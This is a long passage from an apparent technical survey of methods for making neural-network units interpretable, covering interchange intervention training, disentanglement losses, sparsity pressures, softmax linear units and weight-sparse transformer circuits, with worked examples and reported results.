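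The guarantee covers only the network's answers, so it doesn't ensure that a unit carries only its own variable. In an example from the paper, a network must output whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both true (1) rather than false (0). Unit 1, assigned to x₁, computes 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂, and unit 2, assigned to x₂, computes 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂. The network answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1. It is right on all four inputs but wrong on 6 of the 32 possible swaps. For instance, if both inputs are true in the base and only x₁ is true in the source, replacing unit 1's value with its value from the source gives 0.45 + 0.55 = 1, so the network answers "false" when the correct answer is "true".

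One training update corrects all six. The causal model is then an abstraction of the network, although the loss isn't zero. But unit 1 now computes about 0.50x₁ + 0.05x₂, so its value is 0.55 if both inputs are true and 0.50 if only x₁ is. Anyone who reads unit 1 can still work out x₂ whenever x₁ is true, which would count as leakage in a concept bottleneck.

The proof must also cover every pair of inputs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. For MQNLI, Geiger and colleagues drew 20 sources for each of 50,000 base examples, which gives a million pairs, but the training set of 500,000 examples has 250 billion pairs. A network can also do well on training pairs but fail on new ones. The image network that swapped only between matching positions had 99.5 percent accuracy after swaps on training images and 16.9 percent on test images. In practice, researchers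 report accuracy on sampled swaps, which is useful evidence but not a proof.

Even testing every pair would cover only values that the units take on some input. Suppose a third unit also holds a + b, and the network uses this copy only when unit 1 is zero. If a and b are always positive, no swap sets unit 1 to zero, so the network passes every test. But ablating unit 1 by setting it to zero leaves the output unchanged, because the network then uses the copy.

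### A stricter loss for the unassigned units

Unassigned units can also affect the output without increasing the swap loss. In the network that works correctly, unit 1 holds a + b and unit 2 holds c. Suppose we add units 3 and 4, which both hold a + b, and make the output unit 1 + unit 2 + unit 3 − unit 4. The new units cancel on every input, so the network passes every swap of unit 1. But swapping unit 3 alone also changes the output from 6 to 12, as though the designer had assigned the sum to unit 3.

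Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, addressed this by swapping the unassigned parts too. Their strictness loss requires the answer to stay correct for the base when an unassigned part takes its value from the source:

L_strict = Σ Loss(correct answer for base, N_U(base, source)), where U is an unassigned part

Swapping unit 3 would now produce a loss. The designer also has to assign a unit to c, because the strictness loss would otherwise train unit 2 to stop representing c. Training uses the task, swap and strictness losses in turn.

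Gupta and colleagues trained 86 small transformers to have known internal mechanisms, so that they could test tools that search for such mechanisms. For 85 of these, the causal model came from Tracr, which compiles short programs into transformer weights. They assigned the causal model's variables to whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks instead of single units.

They evaluated 16 of these models closely, along with one that completes sentences with the right person's name. With the original method, swapping unassigned parts often changed the answer. With the strict method, swapping most unassigned parts had no effect, and swapping the worst one changed 9 percent of the answers.

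Setting parts to zero gave different results. In one of the 16 models, zeroing the median unassigned part changed 75 percent of the answers, although replacing the same parts with their average values had almost no effect. The strictness loss allows an unassigned part to contribute a constant, and later layers can come to depend on it. Gupta and colleagues say the intended mechanisms may not be entirely accurate, but they add that researchers widely regard zeroing as unreliable. Either way, deleting parts of a network trained on swaps isn't necessarily safe.

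The strictness loss also covers only inputs from the task. Each of these models performs a single task, so they can't show whether the loss would work in a model that has to store many concepts in the same units.

### Why the units have to be fixed in advance

Researchers also use interchange interventions to study normally trained networks. These networks rarely represent a variable on particular units, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls the dimensions of hidden vectors "not an ideal unit of analysis". Researchers therefore usually transform the activation vector, swap some of the transformed coordinates, and then transform it back. For example, distributed alignment search freezes the network and trains a rotation until the swaps have the right effect.

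The definition of causal abstraction does not limit the transformation to a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if any invertible transformation is allowed, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activation vectors and that, for each possible answer, some activation vector in each layer leads to it.

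In the arithmetic example, if every input has its own activation vector, a flexible enough map can identify the source as (4, 5, 6), compute that a + b is 9 and store the 9 in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the reverse map can return any activation vector that makes the network output 12. The swap succeeds even if the network never computes a + b, because the map does the addition.

Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". Their algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear map, swaps gave the right answer every time in untrained models with random weights, but worked less well in the two smallest models after full training. With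 a rotation, swaps in the 410-million-parameter model were nearly perfect only after full training.

The nonlinear maps failed when the test sentences used names absent from training, so they had partly memorised the examples. Testing on new inputs therefore helps detect memorisation. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

Interchange intervention training avoids this problem if the designer fixes the units before training and swaps their raw values. There is no map to train, so any learning must happen in the network itself. If the later layers use a lookup table to pass the test, that table is part of how the network works. The network can still overfit to the training pairs, but measuring its accuracy on new inputs would reveal this.

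Assigning a variable to a large block of units gives the network back some freedom in how it stores the variable. Suppose S is assigned to two units, and the network stores a on one and b on the other. A swap moves both, so the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 and the network passes, although neither unit holds the sum. In ReaSCAN, each variable had at least 25 units, and in BERT the single variable had all 768 units of a vector. These experiments show which block the answer depends on, but not that the variable lies on an axis or that the block holds it in a simple form.

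A designer who wants one concept on one axis has to assign it to a single unit. The swap loss still wouldn't determine the unit's scale or sign. For example, unit 1 could hold −2(a + b) if its outgoing weight were −0.5. An extra loss that trains the unit on labels would make its value directly readable.

### Uses since 2022

The causal model can be another neural network instead of a hand-written program. In *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021) applied this to distillation, where a small student network learns to imitate a large teacher, by using the teacher as the causal model. The researchers matched the layers of a 12-layer BERT teacher to those of students with three or six layers, swapped about 30 percent of the token vectors in matching layers and trained the student to give the same output as the teacher. They added this loss to three standard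 ones for predicting masked words, matching the teacher's outputs and matching its final hidden vectors.

| Student | Perplexity (lower is better) | GLUE, language understanding | SQuAD, question answering (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, standard distillation | 29.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 |
| 3 layers, with swaps | 24.9 | 69.4 | 70.5 |
| 6 layers, standard distillation | 15.7 | 75.8 | 80.0 |
| 6 layers, with swaps | 13.6 | 76.7 | 81.3 |

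These are averages over 15 runs, and swaps helped in every comparison. The students' units are no easier to understand, though, because the teacher's units have no names either.

Esponera and Cinà (2025), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, came closer to the original aim. They predicted blood glucose after breakfast in people with type 1 diabetes. Their causal model was a simulator with 13 variables, such as the amount of insulin in the liver, and their network had a separate module for each. Training on swaps reduced the typical prediction error by about 16 mg/dL at 30 minutes and 23 mg/dL at 45 minutes, with smaller gains at one and two hours. The separate swap losses also showed which parts of the simulator the network had learned well.

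The patients were also simulated, with 200 used for training and validation and 30 for testing. The causal model therefore described them far better than it would describe real people. Esponera and Cinà warn that if the causal model is wrong, the method trains the network to reproduce the mistake. They had already simplified their own causal model by removing terms that made two pairs of variables depend on each other.

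Interchange intervention training has been harder to apply to language models. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (2022) uses it to train models that read pieces of words to represent single characters as well. Its tasks include reversing and unscrambling words, for which a short program can compute the right answer after any swap. *pyvene*, a software library by Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), lets researchers set up this kind of training for GPT-2 in a few lines of code, so the software is no longer much of an obstacle.

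More recently, *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-2 small to explain the decisions of a classifier that reads images and text. A second classifier reads GPT-2's output, and a swap loss trains this second classifier to react as the original does when both receive swaps in the same random 20 percent of their units. This ties the explanation to the original classifier's behaviour, but it doesn't determine which concept any unit represents.

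Other recent work uses swaps to find concepts in existing language models. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) trains a nonlinear map on pairs of prompts with and without a feature, so the objection to flexible maps applies to it. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) searches for a subspace, as distributed alignment search does, but without a written causal model or hand-picked pairs. It performed about as well as distributed alignment search when given the same amount of data.

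Interchange intervention training requires a causal model, though finding a concept may not. The researcher has to supply this model, as Tomaszewski (2026) notes in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* This is easy for arithmetic or spelling. But for a concept such as "legal text", the researcher would have to state which token should come next in a recipe if the value of "legal text" came from a contract and everything else stayed the same, and no short program can do that.

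## Disentanglement losses

Disentanglement losses don't require the designer to write down the steps of the task, as interchange intervention training does, and the original ones don't even use labels. They assume that a few independent properties, called factors of variation, generate the data. In dSprites, a standard set of test images, the factors are the shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position of a simple figure. The aim is to give each factor its own unit, so that moving the figure sideways changes the value of only one unit.

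### The beta-VAE and its successors

Most of these losses extend the variational autoencoder, or VAE. Instead of a single value for each unit j, its encoder produces a mean μⱼ and a spread σⱼ, and the decoder receives a random value from the normal distribution they define. The loss is

L = reconstruction error + β × ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far each unit's probability distribution is from the prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The term is zero if every unit matches the prior for every input, but then the units carry no information about the input. A unit with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 adds about 2.3 to the term.

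An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and the β-VAE (2017) uses a larger value. At β = 4, the same unit adds 9.2 to the loss, so it is worth using only if it lowers the reconstruction loss by more than that. Units that don't help enough turn into noise, and the decoder learns to ignore them. A high β also makes reconstructions worse, so *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) proposed gradually raising the amount of information the units may carry as training proceeds.

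Two successors penalise dependence between units instead of information in general. They are FactorVAE, from *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), and β-TCVAE, from *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (2018). Both put extra weight on the total correlation:

TC = KL( q(z) ‖ q(z₁) × q(z₂) × … × q(z_d) )

Here q(z) is the distribution of the whole vector over the dataset, and q(zⱼ) is the distribution of unit j alone. TC is zero only if the units are statistically independent, meaning that knowing some of them gives no information about the others. A third method, DIP-VAE, penalises only covariances. Steerling-8B's independence loss does the same between known and unknown concepts.

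### Why independence does not determine the axes

Suppose the horizontal position a and the size b of a figure are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution. An ideal network would put a on unit 1 and b on unit 2. Now rotate the two units by 45 degrees:

u = (a − b)/√2 and v = (a + b)/√2

Both u and v have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so (u, v) has the same distribution as (a, b) and its total correlation is also zero. A decoder that first reverses the rotation produces the same images, but moving the figure sideways now changes both units. Rotating by any other angle also preserves the distribution and, with a matching decoder, the images, so neither the images nor a penalty on dependence can identify the right axes.

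The problem also affects distributions other than the normal once nonlinear changes are allowed. The normal distribution looks the same from every direction, so rotating it changes nothing. Rotation does change the distribution of two independent factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, because they fill a square. But Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that for any two or more independent factors z with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, although almost everywhere each entry of f(z) depends on every factor.

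The proof reduces the general case to the normal one:

1. Replace each factor's value with the share of cases that lie below it. This gives independent factors spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each share with the standard normal value that has the same share below it.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries. The results are still independent and normal, but each one mixes all the factors.
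4. Reverse step 2, then step 1.

For example, suppose two factors are already uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and have the values (0.84, 0.5). Step 2 gives about (1, 0), a rotation by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), and reversing step 2 gives (0.76, 0.76). If only the first factor changes, from 0.84 to 0.5, both entries of the result change from 0.76 to 0.5.

A method trained only on the images cannot distinguish z from f(z), and units that match the components of one are mixtures of the components of the other. Disentanglement can still succeed, depending on whether the assumptions built into the method suit the data.

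### Why VAEs favour some axes anyway

Beta-VAEs often put factors on axes, even though the VAE's prior is the same in every direction. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) traced this to the encoder's noise. The encoder gives each unit its own noise spread, a simplification that makes the loss easy to compute. It can therefore stretch the noise along an axis but not along a diagonal.

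In the paper's example, the decoder turns two units (x, y) into three outputs, (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y). If the noise in x and y has standard deviations σₓ and σᵧ, it adds an average squared error of 50σₓ² + 3σᵧ². The coefficient for x is 4² + 3² + 5² = 50, and the one for y is 1² + 1² + 1² = 3. The KL term penalises small standard deviations. If we suppose that it fixes the product σₓσᵧ at 1, the error is smallest, at about 24.5, when x has less noise than y.

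After a rotation by 45 degrees, with the decoder adjusted to compensate, the figures are 30.5 and 22.5. The decoder would work equally well without noise, but noise in either unit now does much harm, and the lowest possible error is 52.4. In general, the error is lowest when the units change the output in perpendicular directions. Principal component analysis (PCA), a classical way to find the main directions of variation in data, also produces perpendicular directions.

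Rolínek and colleagues tested this by letting the encoder stretch its noise in any direction. The beta-VAE's disentanglement score on dSprites, which ranges from 0 to 1, fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to a plain autoencoder's 0.09.

If the factors have equally large effects, the noise no longer favours particular axes. With perpendicular effects of 25 and 25, for example, every rotation leaves both figures at 25. In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021), Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius slightly altered standard test images to hide the differences in variance that favour particular axes, while preserving every factor. The leading VAE methods then failed to disentangle the factors, while a method that wasn't based on VAEs did as well as before. Much of the VAEs' success on these benchmarks therefore seems to come from a lucky match between the named factors and the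 main directions of variation.

### Measuring disentanglement

A good score could mean that each unit carries only one factor (modularity) or that each factor lies on only one unit (compactness). The popular mutual information gap (MIG) measures compactness. For each factor, it takes the information about that factor in the most informative unit, subtracts the information in the second most informative unit, and divides by the factor's entropy. The score is the average over factors.

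*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) introduced InfoM, a measure of modularity. InfoM calculates how much of each unit's total information about the factors concerns its main factor. It then averages these shares over units and rescales the result, so that 0 means each unit's information is spread evenly over all factors and 1 means each unit has information about only one.

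The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose factors A and B are independent coin tosses, each 0 or 1:

| What the units hold | MIG | InfoM |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 holds A, unit 2 holds B | 1 | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 both hold A, unit 3 holds B | 0.5 | 1 |
| Unit 1 holds 2A + B, unit 2 holds nothing | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, unit 1 has a different value for each combination of A and B, so it gives full information about both. MIG is perfect even though the unit is polysemantic. Deleting one unit removes a concept cleanly only if that unit encodes no other concept and no other unit encodes the same one, so both measures need to be high.

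### Luck and the choice of loss

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six methods, six penalty strengths for each method and 50 random seeds. On average, the choice of method explained 37 percent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59 percent, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41 percent. The seed therefore mattered about as much as the method, and a good run with a poorly chosen strength often scored higher than a bad run with a well-chosen strength.

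This problem is harder to avoid because neither reconstruction error nor the other label-free measures tested reliably identified the good runs. Copying the best settings from one dataset to another did at least as well as a random choice in only 59 percent of trials, and in 55 percent when the metric changed too.

The penalties also did not make the units fully independent. They made the units' random samples less correlated, but the correlation between the units' means generally rose as the penalty grew. The exception was a version of DIP-VAE that penalises covariances between the means directly. People normally use the means as the representation, so a monitor would read the more correlated values.

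### Adding labels, pairs or time

A few labels help considerably. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues, 2019) trains a VAE on images with labels for only 100 of them, or 0.01 percent of dSprites. Much like the concept loss in a bottleneck, an extra loss trains unit 1 to match factor 1, unit 2 to match factor 2, and so on, which lets the designer choose the axis for each factor.

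Training on 100 labels did better in 70.5 percent of comparisons than training without labels and using the 100 labels only to pick the best model. When each label had a 10 percent chance of being random, it did better in 67.5 percent. The two approaches tied when the labels covered only two factors. That case is the most relevant for placing just one or two concepts, but the metrics averaged over all factors, so the tie doesn't show how well training placed the labelled ones.

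Pairs of images can replace labels. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello et al., 2020) uses pairs that share some factors, such as two views of a robot arm a moment apart. Unlike single images, these pairs can show whether a representation is aligned with the factors. If only one factor changes between the images, an aligned representation changes in one unit, while a rotated one changes in several.

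Ada-GVAE trains on pairs of images without labels for which factors changed. It measures how much each unit's distribution differs between the two images and sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest differences. If the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0, the threshold is 1.55, so the first two units get the same averaged distribution for both images and only the third can represent the change.

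They proved that, under certain conditions, such pairs determine the factors up to their order and a separate rescaling of each. Without labels, the method also did about as well as unsupervised models selected with labels. If the factors each pair shares are known, the designer can assign them to chosen units. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) analysed this approach along with other kinds of partial supervision. However, an older method that relied on annotations of the changed factors did worse when the annotations named only one of several.

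Videos provide ready-made pairs of frames. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (Klindt, Schott et al., 2020) measured over 300,000 changes in the positions and sizes of objects in videos and found that most were small and a few were large. Its model, SlowVAE, therefore penalises the absolute change in each unit between frames.

This penalty depends on the axes. A change of 1 in a single unit gives a penalty of 1, but after a 45-degree rotation it becomes a change of 0.71 in each of two units, which gives a penalty of 1.41. Squaring the changes would give 1 in both cases, and a version of the model with a squared penalty did much worse.

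On outlines of pedestrians from driving videos, the average correlation between factors and their best-matching units was 79.6 percent for SlowVAE, 67.6 percent for Ada-GVAE and 58.5 percent for an older method. But when simple shapes moved as objects do in real videos, all three scored between 48 and 52 percent. The proof for SlowVAE doesn't determine the order or sign of the units, so the designer can't choose which unit represents which factor.

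### Constraining the units themselves

Another approach restricts the values units can take. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) borrows two restrictions from the brain, where neurons can't fire at negative rates and firing uses energy. Its networks keep activations at or above zero and penalise squared activations and weights.

Suppose two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, each range from −1 to 1. If each has its own unit, adding 1 to both units keeps them from going negative, and the squares of these offsets add up to 2. If the units instead hold a rotated mix, such as 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ and 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂, each can fall to −1.4. Each then needs an offset of 1.4, and the squares add up to 3.92. The variances are the same in both cases, so mixing the factors only increases the energy.

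Whittington and colleagues proved that, in simple linear networks, the lowest-energy solution puts at most one factor on each unit. They also published a more general theorem for networks that receive only mixtures of the factors, but the original version was too broad. The corrected version adds the assumptions that each unit is a linear function of the factors and that the output weights have a fixed total size.

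The factors don't have to be fully independent. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the extreme combinations matter most. In the example above, a single unit holding e₁ + e₂ needs an offset of 2, with a square of 4, because both factors can be −1 at once. Two separate units each need an offset of 1, and the squares add up to 2. But if the data never contain that combination and the sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed unit needs an offset of 1.2, with a square of 1.44. Mixing then gives a smaller total than separating, provided the factors are still uncorrelated.

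In one dataset, removing a single data point changed the best solution from separate to mixed. In nonlinear networks, removing extreme combinations did far more harm than introducing a similar amount of dependence in other ways. A designer who relies on this method should therefore include rare extreme combinations in the data, such as very small figures at the far left.

Hsu and colleagues instead allowed each unit only ten learned values and applied unusually strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The encoder has to describe every image by combining a few values per unit, which encourages it to use each value consistently. They compared modularity (InfoM) across methods:

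| Model | Average of four datasets | Shapes3D, simple computer graphics | MPI3D, images of a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Beta-VAE | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Nonnegative units with an energy cost | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Quantized units | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

Without the strong weight decay, the quantized model's average fell to 0.63. This is a large improvement over the VAE methods, but the benchmarks may favour a quantized model because their factors also take a limited number of values. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this and say they don't fully understand why the method works so well. All the methods did worse on the robot images than on the simple graphics.

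### Naming the units

Researchers in 2026 have continued to look for extra information that can separate factors. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) trains a VAE on pairs of actions and the observations that follow, and links each action to the properties it affects. An experimenter who knows what each action does can then tell what the matching units represent. The tests include a moving particle and small quantum systems. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows that a guarantee of disentanglement may cover only some factors. In one simulated system, the theory guaranteed that the model would separate the stiffness of a spring, but gave no guarantee for the damping.

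*Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2026) separates factors without labels, using a scheme that normally spreads each symbol over a whole vector. Separating factors therefore doesn't always put them on axes. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) applies disentanglement to flow matching, a newer way to train generative models.

Without labels or known actions, a disentanglement loss such as Oskin's doesn't determine which unit represents which factor. This is easy to fix if the factors are well separated, because a few labelled examples are enough to identify each unit's factor.

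A mismatch between the factors and the concept the designer wants is harder to fix. The benchmarks have only a few factors, which their creators varied separately, and Locatello and colleagues gave each of their 12,000 models ten units. In ordinary text, the concept "legal text" correlates with formality, sentence length and many other properties, so a method that looks for independent factors is unlikely to give it its own unit. The designer would need labels for the concept, and could then use them to train a chosen unit directly.

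## Sparsity and other pressures toward one concept per unit

Disentanglement losses suit data generated by a few independent factors. Language has far more concepts than that, but only a few of them are present in any one passage. Sparsity constraints make use of this by limiting how many units can be active at once or how many weights can be nonzero. Keeping each concept on its own unit usually requires fewer active units or nonzero weights than mixing concepts across units.

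### Why sparsity favours the axes

An L1 penalty adds the absolute values of the activations to the loss. Suppose one layer has concept A on axis 1 and concept B on axis 2, and another layer holds the same code rotated by 30 degrees. Rounded to two decimals, the penalties are:

| Input | On the axes | Penalty | Rotated | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.87, 0.5) | 1.37 |
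| B alone | (0, 1) | 1 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 1.37 |
| A and B | (1, 1) | 2 | (0.37, 1.37) | 1.73 |

The rotated code's penalty is 37 percent higher than the axis-aligned code's when one concept is present, but 13 percent lower when both are. If each concept appears independently in 5 percent of inputs, the average penalty is 0.10 on the axes and 0.13 after the rotation. Placing the concepts on the axes gives a lower average penalty than any rotation as long as each concept appears in less than about 59 percent of inputs. As with SlowVAE's penalty, squaring the values would remove this advantage.

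A top-k rule enforces sparsity directly by keeping the k largest activations and setting the rest to zero. With k = 1, the layer on the axes still represents A alone or B alone perfectly, while the rotated layer loses its smaller coordinate each time.

Sparse weights also favour the axes, because a layer needs fewer nonzero weights when each concept has its own unit. With two concepts on the axes of two units, each unit needs one incoming and one outgoing weight, so the layer needs four. After the rotation, each unit needs weights from both concepts and to both outputs, for a total of eight. With 1,000 concepts on 1,000 units, the layer needs 2,000 weights on the axes and up to 2 million after a rotation. This argument assumes that the neighbouring layers also keep concepts on axes, so the weights have to be sparse throughout the network.

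### Softmax linear units

An early attempt changed only the activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function in a transformer's feed-forward blocks with

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x)

Softmax turns a vector into positive shares that add up to 1, and the largest values get most of the total. SoLU multiplies each value by its share, so it changes (4, 0, 0, 0) to about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). The vector (2, 2, 2, 2) is equally long, but each share is only a quarter, so the result is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A concept on one axis therefore passes through almost unchanged, while a concept spread evenly over four units shrinks to a quarter of its length.

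With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller. With a LayerNorm added after SoLU, models at every size up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

Some of the researchers tested whether the units had become easier to interpret by looking at the passages that activated each unit most strongly, without knowing which model the unit came from. They spent a minute or two on each unit and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. SoLU raised the share of interpretable units from about 35 to 60 percent in models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33 to 42 percent in the 64-layer model.

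Elhage and colleagues suspected that the LayerNorm restored performance partly by restoring superposition. SoLU shrinks a spread-out vector, and the LayerNorm's rescaling makes it large again. One of them sorted about a thousand activations of a unit that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, many more of the weak activations were unrelated to those words. The check was informal and not blinded.

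They later lost confidence in the interpretability test too. It covers only strong activations, and a method can make those cleaner while leaving other concepts at low strength on the same units. The rise to 60 percent therefore shows that more units had a recognisable main concept, but not that those units were monosemantic.

### Choosing a solution by its starting point

Networks sometimes reach a monosemantic solution without any penalty. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) randomly compressed 512 features into 64 numbers and trained small networks with 1,024 hidden units to recover them. Each example contained eight features on average. They counted a unit as monosemantic if more than 99.9 percent of its total response to the individual features came from one feature.

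Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic units. At the highest rate, 503 of the features had exactly one monosemantic unit each, and five had two. At low rates, many units responded to a large fraction of the features.

The monosemantic units had negative biases. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its input before the nonlinearity. Suppose a unit receives 0.8 when its own feature is active and 0.2 of interference when another feature is active. A bias of −0.3 lowers these to 0.5 and −0.1, and the ReLU then sets the −0.1 to zero.

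Jermyn and colleagues therefore started all the biases near −1. At first no unit could activate, so there was no gradient to learn from. They slowly shrank the biases towards zero until units began to activate, and stopped shrinking them for the second half of training. The networks then became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with a similar loss. An L1 penalty on the activations did about as well at its best setting, but too strong a penalty harmed performance.

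The method had limits even in this simple setting. About 65 units stayed polysemantic. When the task was to compute absolute values, a negative starting bias worked only if the biases also shrank slowly or the learning rate was high. When about 128 features were present at once, twice as many as the 64 input numbers, almost no monosemantic units remained.

### Eight active units out of 8,192

A top-k rule sets the suppressed activations to exactly zero, so a later normalisation cannot restore them. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) applied the rule to the feed-forward blocks of a five-layer language model trained on children's stories. Each block has 8,192 units, 32 times as many as the residual stream, and at most eight are active for any token.

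They scored 100 random units in each of several models. A language model described what was common to the passages that most activated each unit. It then used only this description to guess whether the unit was active in each of 20 new examples, half of which activated it.

| Model | Units per block | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 0.50 |
| Ordinary, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.61 |
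| Ordinary, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.67 |
| Sparse, eight active units | 8,192 | 0.87 |

The third row shows that width alone explains little of the gain. The test is still biased toward strong activations, because these were more likely to be chosen as the active examples, but a description also scores lower if it applies to inputs where the unit is inactive.

The units also affect the output in sensible ways. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 units were enough to give the next word, "eat", 95 percent of its usual probability. One of them responds to hunger, and setting it to −5 times its normal activation made "eat" and "ate" much less likely and unrelated verbs more likely. This is an extreme intervention, since the unit can't be negative in normal use.

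As in Steerling-8B, however, concepts don't have their own axes in the residual stream. Each unit adds its own vector to the stream, which has only 256 dimensions, so the 8,192 vectors can't all be orthogonal.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense block to imitate a sparse one. Each dense unit combined about 150 of the sparse units, which supports the view that polysemantic units can result from compressing many concepts into few units.

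The codebook features method similarly approximates each hidden vector by combining a few vectors from a learned list, called a codebook, as Gao and colleagues describe in their survey. A monitor can read which entries are in use, and many entries have a recognisable meaning. Researchers have tested the method only on fairly small models and a few tasks.

A mixture of experts divides a feed-forward block into smaller blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Some designs aim for monosemantic experts by making them so small and numerous that each can specialise in one concept. An expert in an ordinary mixture is much broader, and Korznikov and colleagues note that its units remain polysemantic.

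### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limited the connections between units. (This is Leo Gao of OpenAI, not Yutong Gao, who led the survey.) They trained transformers on Python code, and after every optimizer step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with all the weights in use and gradually tightened the limit, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activations, but less strictly, allowing about a quarter to be nonzero at each point where a layer reads, computes or writes.

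Sparse weights give the residual stream's axes a role they lack in ordinary transformers. A feed-forward unit with only a few nonzero weights can read or write only a few of the stream's coordinates, so a concept spread over many coordinates takes more nonzero weights to read or write.

To measure how well the models separated computations, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some code. For each task they looked for the smallest set of nodes and connections that could do the task by itself, called a circuit. A node is a feed-forward unit, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one residual coordinate. Their pruning method gives every node an on-off switch and trains the switches to keep both the task loss and the number of nodes left on low. Nodes that are off stay at their average activation.

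At the same task loss, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with a similar overall loss. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the full model severely harmed performance on the task.

One circuit with 12 nodes and 9 connections determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One unit is active for either kind of opening mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string. Some of the circuit's nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data, but others don't.

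Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average, causing the model to close one bracket where it should close two. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an error from the circuit is stronger evidence than a plausible description of it.

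### Whether the circuits describe the full model

Pruning can also find circuits that the full model doesn't use. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained separate sparse and dense models on simple stories and repeated the analysis on three tasks. On two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense ones. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

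In one task, the model had to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. Drori changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, which make no sense as continuations. Pruning still found about 30 nodes that gave these answers with more than 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task.

A node's meaning could also differ between a pruned circuit and the full model. In one pruned circuit, a node indicated whether the first of two names was female and lowered the score of "him" accordingly. In the full model, the same node's activation at the final token did not depend on the first name.

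A third test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two names always had different genders during pruning, so a circuit could succeed by looking only at the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that almost always failed when both names had the same gender, even though the full model was right about 81 percent of the time on those prompts.

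Drori blames the pruning method but does not claim that sparse training is also at fault. Drori also set pruned nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, which may give more faithful circuits. Still, anyone who wants to use a node as a monitor should check what it means in the full model.

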